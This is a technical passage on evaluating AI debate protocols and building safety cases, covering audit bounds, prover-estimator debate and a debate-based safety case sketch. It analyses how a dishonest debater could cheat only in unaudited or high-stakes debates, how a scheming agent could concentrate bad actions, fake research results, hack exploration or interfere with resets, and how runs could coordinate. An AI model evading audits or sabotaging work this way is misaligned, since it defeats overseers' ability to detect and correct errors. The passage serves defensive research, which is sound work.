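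If errors on the same topic are only partly correlated, the formula for the effective number of independent judges applies here too. With a correlation of 0.1, the 30 audits on each topic are worth about 7.7 independent ones, so the 3,000 audits are worth about 770 and the bound is about 0.4%. If the audits find some errors, testers can calculate a confidence interval by resampling whole topics. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* similarly resamples 82 scientific papers instead of treating 65,704 pairs of comments as independent.

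If the testers draw 3,000 debates at random from the company's full log, clustering does not invalidate the bound on the log's average error rate. But that average can be low even if every verdict on one topic is wrong, and that topic may come up more often in next month's debates.

Someone who chooses the questions can make failures far more common than they are in a random sample. If each wording of a question has an independent 0.1% chance of leading to a wrong verdict, a person who tries 1,000 wordings has a 63% chance of finding one that does. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary paraphrases could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, in one case raising it from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

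A dishonest debater could also choose when to cheat. If it can tell which debates the testers will audit, it can argue honestly in those, and the testers will learn nothing from the audits about the rest. The testers can prevent this by choosing the audits at random after the debates have ended. If their check is perfect, the rule of three then holds for that batch of debates, no matter how the debater chose when to cheat. It doesn't hold for later batches, in which the debater may cheat more often.

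Random audits also give little protection against a debater that cheats only when the stakes are high. If it cheats in one debate out of 10,000, a random sample of 3,000 has only a 26% chance of including such a debate. Testers can audit high-stakes debates more often and reweight the results, but they have to know which debates are high-stakes.

With an imperfect check, a debater can also choose errors that the check is likely to miss. Training against the judge can lower $d$ even if the debater doesn't intend to deceive, as it did for the outside jury in Zhou's experiment. A company that measured $d = 50\%$ before training would calculate a bound of 0.2% from 3,000 clean audits. If $d$ has since fallen to 1%, the same audits only support a bound of 10%.

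## Protocols that reject arguments they cannot check

Audits cannot put an upper bound on the rate of errors that auditors never recognize. A company could change the rules of debate so that an argument loses if neither side can check it. Obfuscated arguments would then be rejected, and the company could count the rejections without knowing which side was right. The rule would also reject some correct answers.

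### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover gives an answer and argues for it. The estimator only has to give probabilities. A debate runs as follows:

1. The estimator gives a probability that the prover's claim is true.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
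3. The estimator gives a probability for each sub-claim. If these imply a different probability for the main claim, the prover gains if it predicted the direction of the difference and loses if it predicted the opposite.
4. The prover picks one sub-claim, and the process repeats.
5. At the last level, the judge rules on a claim directly, and the ruling takes the place of the sub-claims' probabilities in the scoring.

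The prover also earns a small reward at the start if the estimator agrees with its answer. The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round, so the reward for exposing a bad estimate late in the debate outweighs earlier losses.

Suppose a false claim rests on 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and nobody knows which. The estimator can give the claim a probability of 0% and each step 99.9%. These estimates are consistent because exactly one step in 1,000 is false. The prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, so it can't predict whether any given estimate is too high or too low. It therefore gets almost no reward, and the protocol rejects the argument.

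Now suppose that all 1,000 steps are true and a dishonest estimator gives the same numbers. The prover knows that every step's probability is too low, but only by 0.1 percentage points, so pointing this out also earns almost nothing. The protocol cannot tell the two arguments apart and rejects both.

### Stability

A true claim can win if it has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion does not flip when the probabilities of its sub-claims change slightly. Let $K$ be the smallest number such that if every sub-claim's probability is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion's probability is off by at most $K\varepsilon$. A lower $K$ means a more stable argument.

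In the 1,000-step argument, $K$ is 1,000. Suppose instead that a claim is true if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so $K$ is 66/17, or about 4. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post about the protocol, give a software example of the opposite kind. A programmer puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but neither the programmer nor a reviewer can say where they are.

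The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, found and fixed by three researchers who have since become coauthors. That version defined stability using each sub-claim's probability given the answers to earlier ones, whereas the corrected version uses each sub-claim's overall probability. The difference matters when mistakes occur together. For example, an estimator could claim an 8% chance that 17 randomly chosen studies out of the 66 are all wrong. Each study's overall probability of being right then falls by only about 2 percentage points, but the conclusion's falls by 8. If each study had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, 17 would almost never be wrong together. The original definition covered only mistakes that were close to independent, so it made some arguments look more stable than they were.

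The corrected theorem shows that, for any prover, some estimator can keep the prover from gaining by giving wrong answers, without needing much more compute than the prover. The proof builds this estimator using the true answers, which can't be done in practice, so training has to find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover. The guarantee holds only on average over a set of questions and assumes that both sides have similar abilities. In the comments on the post, Irving acknowledges that a stronger prover could use arguments that the estimator can't defend against.

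### What testers would measure

If the theory holds in practice, the false acceptance rate $f$ is low even for obfuscated arguments, which makes the acceptance rate much more informative. Suppose a company accepts 40% of answers and has good reason to believe that $f$ is at most 1%. Accepted wrong answers then make up at most 1% of all answers, so at most $0.01/0.40 = 2.5\%$ of the accepted answers are wrong. The company can calculate this bound without reference answers for the target questions.

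The other 60% of answers may be wrong, or they may be correct answers for which the prover had no stable argument. The share of correct answers that the judge accepts, $s$, could therefore be anywhere from about 40% to 100%.

This share is easier to measure than $f$. Testers can run the protocol on claims they know to be true and count the rejections, which obfuscated arguments cannot disguise as successes. This assumes that the test claims are representative. If true claims on the target questions have fewer stable arguments, the protocol will reject more of them than the tests suggest, and the company will mainly lose useful answers. A very high rejection rate would also be a safety problem. If the company accepted only 2% of answers and $f$ were 1%, up to half of the accepted answers could be wrong.

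The prover's average payoff provides another measurement. With $L$ rounds of splitting, the corrected proof implies that the share $c$ of correct answers satisfies

$$c \ge K^{L+1}(V - \eta),$$

where $V$ is the prover's average payoff against a sufficiently good estimator and $\eta$ is a small allowance for the estimator's imperfections. Here $K$ is the limit on instability that the company sets in advance. With $K = 4$ and $L = 3$, a prover that always answers correctly with stable arguments earns at least $1/256$, or about 0.0039. If the observed average is 0.0037 and $\eta$ is 0.0001, at least 92% of the answers are correct.

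Payoffs this small are hard to measure. If individual payoffs had a standard deviation of 0.1, the company would need a million debates to estimate $c$ to within about 5 percentage points. A poorly trained estimator would raise the prover's payoff from wrong answers, making the estimate of $c$ too high. Testers could check for this by holding the prover fixed and training the estimator further. If the prover's payoff keeps falling, the earlier estimate was too optimistic.

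Shared mistakes in the evidence can also bring back false acceptances. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a prover can make an argument stable by backing each judgment with several independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. As with votes among experts, the majority can still be wrong if all the pieces share a mistake, for example because they rest on the same faulty dataset. Asking the judge about each piece separately cannot reveal whether the pieces are independent, so someone has to know how the evidence was produced.

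Systematic mistakes by the judge have a similar effect. Irving gives the example of using debate to supervise AI safety research, where people like to think a new safety scheme will work. A prover could build a stable argument out of claims that judges are too willing to believe.

### Barnes's objection

In a comment on the post, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break claims into parts. She had always seen the difficulty as distinguishing a certain class of honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A protocol that rejects everything that might be obfuscated avoids accepting wrong answers, but does not solve that problem. She added that the stability condition rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right.

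Barnes described two ways in which debate might still work. First, obfuscated arguments might rarely matter in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because debaters usually have a short, stable argument for what they know. She thought the honest debaters in her own physics experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. But she considered counterexamples easy to find. For example, a model that learns to translate without any example translations might translate a sentence correctly without having an argument for its translation that a person could follow. Second, someone might design a protocol that detects when the debaters could easily locate a flaw in an argument, if there were one.

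The researcher Jacob Pfau replied that the result should significantly change the views of most people who know about the problem, unless they had already realized that the problem only threatens the acceptance of true claims. The two positions are compatible because the theorem is a reason to expect a low $f$, as Pfau emphasized, but gives no estimate of $s$, which was Barnes's concern. Brown-Cohen and Irving also say they have not resolved whether most questions have stable arguments.

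Pfau proposed a dataset to measure how often such arguments exist, with questions like "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" The debaters see the textbook's proof and the judge does not. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater has to argue about which proof is more natural or clear. Testers could count how often true answers win, because the textbook supplies the reference answer. Pfau chose these questions as a stand-in for research advice, where it is unclear what would count as independent evidence.

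Irving agreed with Barnes's comment and said his group hoped to build datasets that probe obfuscated arguments. He thought experiments since the original work had been too underpowered to detect the problem. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question, and a test of whether they reach the right answer very reliably. Showing a statistically significant improvement over a baseline takes many debates, which pushes researchers toward cheap and shallow ones.

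### An attempt to train a prover and an estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two language models to debate answers to questions about long passages, one as the prover and one as the estimator. Both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, which has about one billion parameters. Larger commercial models stood in for the human judge. The estimator learned from the judge's labels after every batch of debates, and the prover learned from its rewards after every fifth batch.

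The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover's average reward was mostly negative, although the theory predicts that the estimator's probabilities will become accurate and the prover will learn to answer correctly. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters also showed no clear learning. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator assigned nearly everything a probability close to 50%, even though it could read the passage.

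Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way language models learn, and describe it as structural rather than a matter of scale. The experiment is weak evidence for this. The one-billion-parameter prover trained on at most 100 batches, which gave it only about 20 updates, and its behavior barely changed. It never came close to exploiting the estimator or settling into a stable strategy. Guan and Hou list the small models and shallow debates among the likely reasons for the lack of learning, and they do not regard the result as a refutation of the protocol.

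The experiment also does not measure how the protocol handles obfuscation, because it included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws and the judge labeled the sub-claims throughout the debate. Obfuscation depends on sub-claims that nobody can feasibly evaluate. The experiment does show that the right incentives are not enough if the models cannot yet split a claim sensibly or estimate probabilities. Guan and Hou suggest training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and testing obfuscation only after joint training works.

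### Sampling the sub-claims

A newer protocol does not need an estimator that has learned to counter a particular prover. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the prover splits a claim into sub-claims and states which are true. The opponent then calculates $K$ for the argument. If $K$ is above an agreed limit, the argument is too sensitive to mistakes in its sub-claims, and the prover loses immediately. Otherwise the opponent picks a sub-claim at random, and the process repeats until the judge rules on a single claim.

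In the example with 99 studies, the prover says that 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, the prover must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66, so checking one at random finds a mistake with probability at least 17/66, or about 1 in 4. If the prover had said that only 50 studies supported the claim, a single mistake could overturn the argument, and the opponent would object that it was too sensitive. For more complicated arguments, the opponent calculates how often to pick each sub-claim so that it picks a false one with probability at least $1/K$, without having to work out which sub-claims are false.

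Over $L$ levels, each run exposes a wrong answer with probability at least $K^{-L}$. If the company repeats the debate $N$ times and rejects the answer whenever the prover loses a run, then

$$f \le (1 - K^{-L})^N.$$

With $K = 4$ and $L = 3$, 191 runs bring $f$ below 5%. This takes far less work than checking every claim at the bottom, since splitting each claim into 99 parts over three levels produces 970,299 of them. The bound applies to every question, whatever the prover does, whereas prover-estimator debate only gives an average. Testers can calculate the bound without test questions, as long as the judge's rulings at the bottom are correct.

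Judges make mistakes, and repeating the protocol gives them more chances to reject a correct answer. If the judge had an independent 1% chance of wrongly ruling against a true claim at the end of each run, a correct answer would have an 85% chance of failing at least one of the 191 runs. The company could allow the prover a few losses, but it would then need more runs to catch wrong answers. If the judge consistently believes certain false claims, a dishonest prover can base its arguments on them, and the bound no longer holds.

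Too few runs could also reward dishonesty in training. In a single run with these settings, a wrong answer might win up to 98% of the time, while a correct answer whose only arguments are too sensitive always loses. A prover rewarded for single runs could therefore learn to give a wrong answer with a stable argument when the correct answer has none.

This protocol's records distinguish two kinds of rejection. A ruling by the judge against a sub-claim is evidence that the prover made a mistake, but an answer may still be correct if it was rejected because the opponent objected that the argument was too sensitive. A company can count the sensitivity objections on its target questions to see how often the prover failed to offer a stable argument, but the count doesn't show how many of the rejected answers were correct.

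The new protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, so it cannot establish true claims that have only sensitive arguments. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do this with few rulings if it can consult human judgment only by asking questions. A checker needs at least 900 rulings to be right at least 95% of the time about an argument with 1,000 separate steps that must all be true. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) encounter the same limit in *How to Avoid Debate*, which uses a single prover and no opponent. One of their methods relies on spot checks and works only if a few wrong answers cannot change the result. They suggest that many tasks could meet this condition if the company rephrased each question or asked several people and took the majority answer.

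## How low the error rate must be for a safety case

How low an error rate has to be depends on how much harm a wrong answer can do. In dangerous industries, engineers address this with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains that a safety case must reach a conclusion about outcomes, so it is not enough to show that a company followed a standard or ran the best available tests.

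AI companies have started to adopt the idea of safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as a goal to work toward, because it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

### The debate sketch

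Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined such an argument for a system trained with debate. In their scenario, an AI company uses an agent for its internal research, and the main danger is that the agent sabotages the work, for example by faking results. The agent runs in a datacenter with no outside connection. Developers send it a question that would take a person a week or two, and about 12 hours later it returns something like a research paper. They then reset the datacenter.

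The safety case rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well is wrong in at most a share $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. During use, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit $\varepsilon$, because the company keeps training the agent on debates about its actual work.
4. An agent with error rate $\varepsilon$ cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

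Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of the agent's answers and actions that are wrong, which can differ from the share of debates that end in a wrong verdict. For example, a judge that rarely errs but always accepts one kind of wrong answer may teach the agent to give answers of that kind often.

The argument holds only if all four claims are true. If a reviewer has 90% confidence in each claim and the claims are independent, the reviewer should have $0.9^4$, or about 66%, confidence in the argument. If the claims may be related, adding up the four 10% doubts gives a minimum confidence of 60%. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, describe both rules but no longer recommend them for general use, partly because they give very low confidence in long arguments. The rules suit this case fairly well because the argument depends on every claim.

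### A proof in place of measured answers

The second claim sets the error rate. To support it, Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with an idealized "full debate" rather than comparing the agent's answers with the truth, because the company needs debate for answers that people cannot check. In the full debate, the debaters would produce every possible argument and counterargument, and simulated human judges would rule on every branch. With ten possible arguments at each of six turns, an ordinary debate would follow only one of a million branches.

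The argument has two parts. A mathematical proof should show that a well-trained agent gives nearly the same answers as the full debate, and other evidence should show that the full debate usually reaches the truth, even with small errors. Measured error rates support the second part. For example, trial debates can test whether human judges rule correctly on individual claims.

This approach makes the assumptions explicit, but it doesn't remove the need for them. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge several gaps:

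- **Human error.** They expect judges' random mistakes to average out over training, so they worry mainly about systematic ones. Testers could compare rulings with known answers in mathematics, but the results might not carry over to questions without known answers. It is also unclear how much systematic error would be acceptable.
- **Flaws in the full debate.** A debater could use a word in different senses in different branches, as happened with "the iceberg" in the OpenAI physics debates. A judge who sees only the end of each branch would miss this. Cross-examination guards against it, but prover-estimator debate does not.
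- **Obfuscated arguments.** The full debate would expose them by checking every step, but an ordinary debate may not. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to reject them, and that protocol needs stable arguments. The sketch offers no evidence that the full debate is stable enough.
- **Exploration hacking.** A model could avoid trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. For example, a critic might never use an objection that it doesn't want people to know about. Training would then appear to have finished although better play was possible. One proposed check is to sample many outputs from a trusted model and estimate how much reward the trained model is missing.

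They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases in general rely too much on failing to find problems in a finished system. Aircraft engines, for example, are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and tests are only one part of the argument for their safety. The debate sketch partly meets this objection, since its first two claims are about training and the third covers the period of use.

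### How many bad actions the setting can tolerate

The fourth claim requires a calculation. Let $n$ be the number of actions the agent takes in one run, and $Z$ the number of bad actions it would need to cause serious harm. Buhl and colleagues cannot tell which errors the judge will miss, so they assume that every error does as much damage as possible. If errors are independent, the chance of serious harm in a run is

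$$\Pr(X \ge Z) = 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{Z-1}\binom{n}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{n-i},$$

where $X$ is the number of bad actions. Suppose that $n = 1{,}000$ and $Z = 5$:

| Error rate ($\varepsilon$) | Expected bad actions per run | Chance of at least 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.4% |
| 0.2% | 2 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 56% |
| 1% | 10 | 97% |

Raising the error rate from 0.1% to 0.5% makes serious harm about 150 times as likely, so small mistakes in estimating $\varepsilon$ matter a great deal. If the company thinks there is a 90% chance that the rate is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 0.5%, the chance of harm is about 6%. Using the average rate of 0.14% in the formula would give only 1.4%.

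The risk also grows with the number of runs. With an error rate of 0.1%, the chance that at least one of 200 independent runs causes serious harm is about 52%. A company that plans hundreds of runs needs a much lower error rate than one that plans a single run.

### Coordinated errors

Errors can be correlated even when nobody intends it, because a difficult task tends to cause several mistakes at once. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an example with two steps that each fail 5% of the time. If the failures were independent, both steps would fail in 0.25% of cases. With the correlation measured in the study, both fail in 1.7% of cases, nearly seven times as often. The correlation also lowers the chance that at least one step fails, from 9.75% to 8.3%, but that helps little when harm requires several failures.

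A scheming agent could do much worse. With an error rate of 0.1%, it has an average of one bad action per run to spend. It could behave perfectly in 80% of runs and take exactly five bad actions in each of the others. The error rate would still be 0.1%, but the chance of serious harm in a run would be 20% instead of 0.4%. No pattern of errors can do worse than this, because

$$\Pr(X \ge Z) \le \frac{n\varepsilon}{Z}$$

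however the errors depend on one another. To guarantee a risk of at most 0.4% per run without assuming independence, the company would need an error rate of 0.002%, which is 50 times lower. Supporting that rate would take about 150,000 clean audits by auditors who catch every error, compared with 3,000 for a rate of 0.1%.

Resetting the datacenter is meant to stop the agent from building on bad actions from earlier runs. If the agent could build on them, one bad action in each of five runs would be enough. Buhl and colleagues note that the agent might interfere with the reset. Separate runs might also coordinate without communicating, since they use the same model and may make the same choices.

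### Low-stakes and high-stakes settings

The sketch applies only to low-stakes settings, where a few decisions can't matter much. Christiano (2021) introduced this idea in *Low-stakes alignment* in order to separate the problem of rewarding the right behavior from the problem of preventing sudden disasters. In such a setting, if the world changes and the agent starts making mistakes, the company can retrain it before the damage becomes serious.

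Let $\rho$ be the most damage that a single decision can do, $k$ the delay before the company can retrain on it, and $T$ the total number of decisions. With a perfect training signal, Christiano aims for a total loss that grows no faster than $\rho k\sqrt{T}$, compared with a system that always does what its developers want. Four times as many decisions would then only double the loss. Buhl and colleagues add a term for an imperfect signal, so the loss grows no faster than

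$$\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\varepsilon' T.$$

The second term is proportional to the number of decisions, so it eventually dominates. If $k = 10$, $\varepsilon' = 0.1\%$ and we ignore constant factors, this happens after 100 million decisions. Retraining limits the loss from adapting to new situations, but it cannot correct errors that the judge keeps rewarding. Christiano also warns that low-stakes settings can be dangerous, because things can get worse through thousands of small changes that people don't understand.

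The argument fails when one bad action is enough to cause serious harm. With $Z = 1$, an error rate of 0.1% gives a 63% chance of serious harm in a run of 1,000 actions. Reducing that chance to 0.4% would require an error rate of about 1 in 250,000. Retraining doesn't help, because it happens after the harm. Buhl and colleagues hope to extend the argument by running debates about many candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, but they are far from confident that this will work.

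A company can also meet the requirement by making harm harder to cause. At an error rate of 0.5%, safeguards that raised $Z$ from 5 to 15 would cut the chance of harm from 56% to 0.02%. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes a similar case, the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the UK in the early 1990s. The software that protected the reactor was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that once in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware backup was more reliable than the original case had claimed.

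*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for deciding whether to deploy AI systems. The method would give credit for a safeguard only if tests show that the safeguard works under realistic failures.

### A worked case

Suppose a company holds a debate about each action its agent proposes and blocks every action the judge rejects. A run again has 1,000 actions, and five bad ones would cause serious harm. Only bad actions that the judge accepts can do damage, so the company needs to know what share of proposed actions are both bad and accepted. It has four pieces of evidence.

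The judge accepted a wrong action in 6 of 20,000 debates about actions that the company could check, an error rate of 0.03%. The 95% upper bound on that rate is about 0.06%.

**Planted flaws.** The company's auditors caught 45 of 50 planted flaws. Their detection rate is therefore about 90%, with a lower limit of 78%.

**Audits.** The auditors examined 10,000 random debates from real use and found no wrong action that the judge had accepted. To allow for uncertainty in both the audit result and the detection rate, we raise the 3 in the $3/(nd)$ bound to 3.7 and use the lower limit on the detection rate, 0.78. The rate of accepted wrong actions is then at most $3.7/(10{,}000 \times 0.78)$, or about 0.05%.

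**Transfer to the target questions.** The verified questions and planted flaws all had short refutations. But in 2% of the real debates, the proposer's argument was too long for the critic or the auditors to check fully. Nobody knows how many of these arguments support wrong actions. The company allows for the possibility that a quarter of them do, which adds 0.5 percentage points to its estimated error rate.

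The first three pieces of evidence agree well. Using the larger of the two bounds, the company would put the rate of ordinary errors at no more than 0.06% and the chance of harm at 0.04% per run. The allowance for long arguments changes this completely:

| Ordinary errors | Allowance for long arguments | Total | Chance of harm per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 0% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| 0.06% | 0.05% | 0.11% | 0.5% |
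| 0.06% | 0.5% | 0.56% | 66% |
| 0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 56% |

Even if the company proved that ordinary errors never happen, the chance of harm would fall only from 66% to 56%. Cutting the allowance to a tenth would reduce the chance of harm to 0.5%. The least certain input, a guess about a quarter of 2% of the debates, matters far more than the 30,000 debates the company scored or audited.

The table also assumes that errors are independent. A debater that has learned to build obfuscated arguments could use several in the same run, so the second row's 0.5% could be as high as 22%.

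The evidence can also go out of date, because the sketch relies on continued training. Srivastava suggests recording which version of a system each piece of evidence came from and when that evidence expires, so that a change to the system invalidates only the evidence that depends on what changed. Nobody has yet tested whether this improves decisions.

### Evidence that shares an assumption

Agreement between the tests and the audits is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent estimates, because both assume that somebody can recognize the errors. Suppose that each of three estimates has a 10% chance of being badly wrong. If they fail independently, all three are wrong only 0.1% of the time. But if 8 of those 10 percentage points come from this shared assumption, all three fail together about 8% of the time. Adding more estimates that rely on the assumption cannot bring the figure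 below 8%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) similarly argues that ten safety techniques that always fail together are no safer than one.

Engineers have studied this problem for safety cases that combine two arguments. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) considers software that has passed many tests and has also been proved to match its specification. If the specification is wrong, the proof establishes the wrong thing, and the testers may also be checking outputs against wrong answers. The paper therefore warns against assuming that two arguments that each give 90% confidence will together give 99%. In one fairly plausible example, the second argument reduced the remaining doubt to a third of its original level.

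They also found that a second argument can sometimes lower confidence even when its result is entirely favorable. This could happen in the worked case. If the real debates had the same 0.03% error rate as the verified ones and the auditors caught 90% of errors, the auditors should have found about 2.7 wrong actions in 10,000 debates. They had about a 7% chance of finding none, as they did. The real debates may contain fewer errors, but the clean audit is also slight evidence that the auditors miss more errors than the planted flaws suggested.

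Doubt about an assumption can matter more than the estimate itself. Bishop and colleagues show that if an expert has doubt $x$ that a failure rate is below $y$, the worst-case probability of failure on the next use is

$$x + y - xy.$$

If an expert is 95% confident in a failure rate of 0.06%, the worst-case probability of failure is about 5.1%, nearly all of it from the 5% chance that the expert is wrong. The calculation is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that the system always fails if the expert is wrong. With 99% confidence in a rate of 0.05%, the worst case falls from about 1% to 0.06% after only 50 uses without a failure. But this reduction requires a perfect check for failures, so it does not apply to errors that the auditors cannot see.

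The company would learn more by testing the shared assumption directly. A red team could defend 1,000 actions known to be wrong, using arguments as long as those in the unchecked 2% of debates. If the judge accepted none of them, the false acceptance rate for such arguments would be at most 0.3%. Even if every action in that 2% were wrong, the judge would wrongly accept at most $0.02 \times 0.003 = 0.006\%$ of all actions. The calculated chance of harm would fall from 66% to about 0.06% per run if the red team was as good as the agent at building obfuscated arguments and errors were independent.
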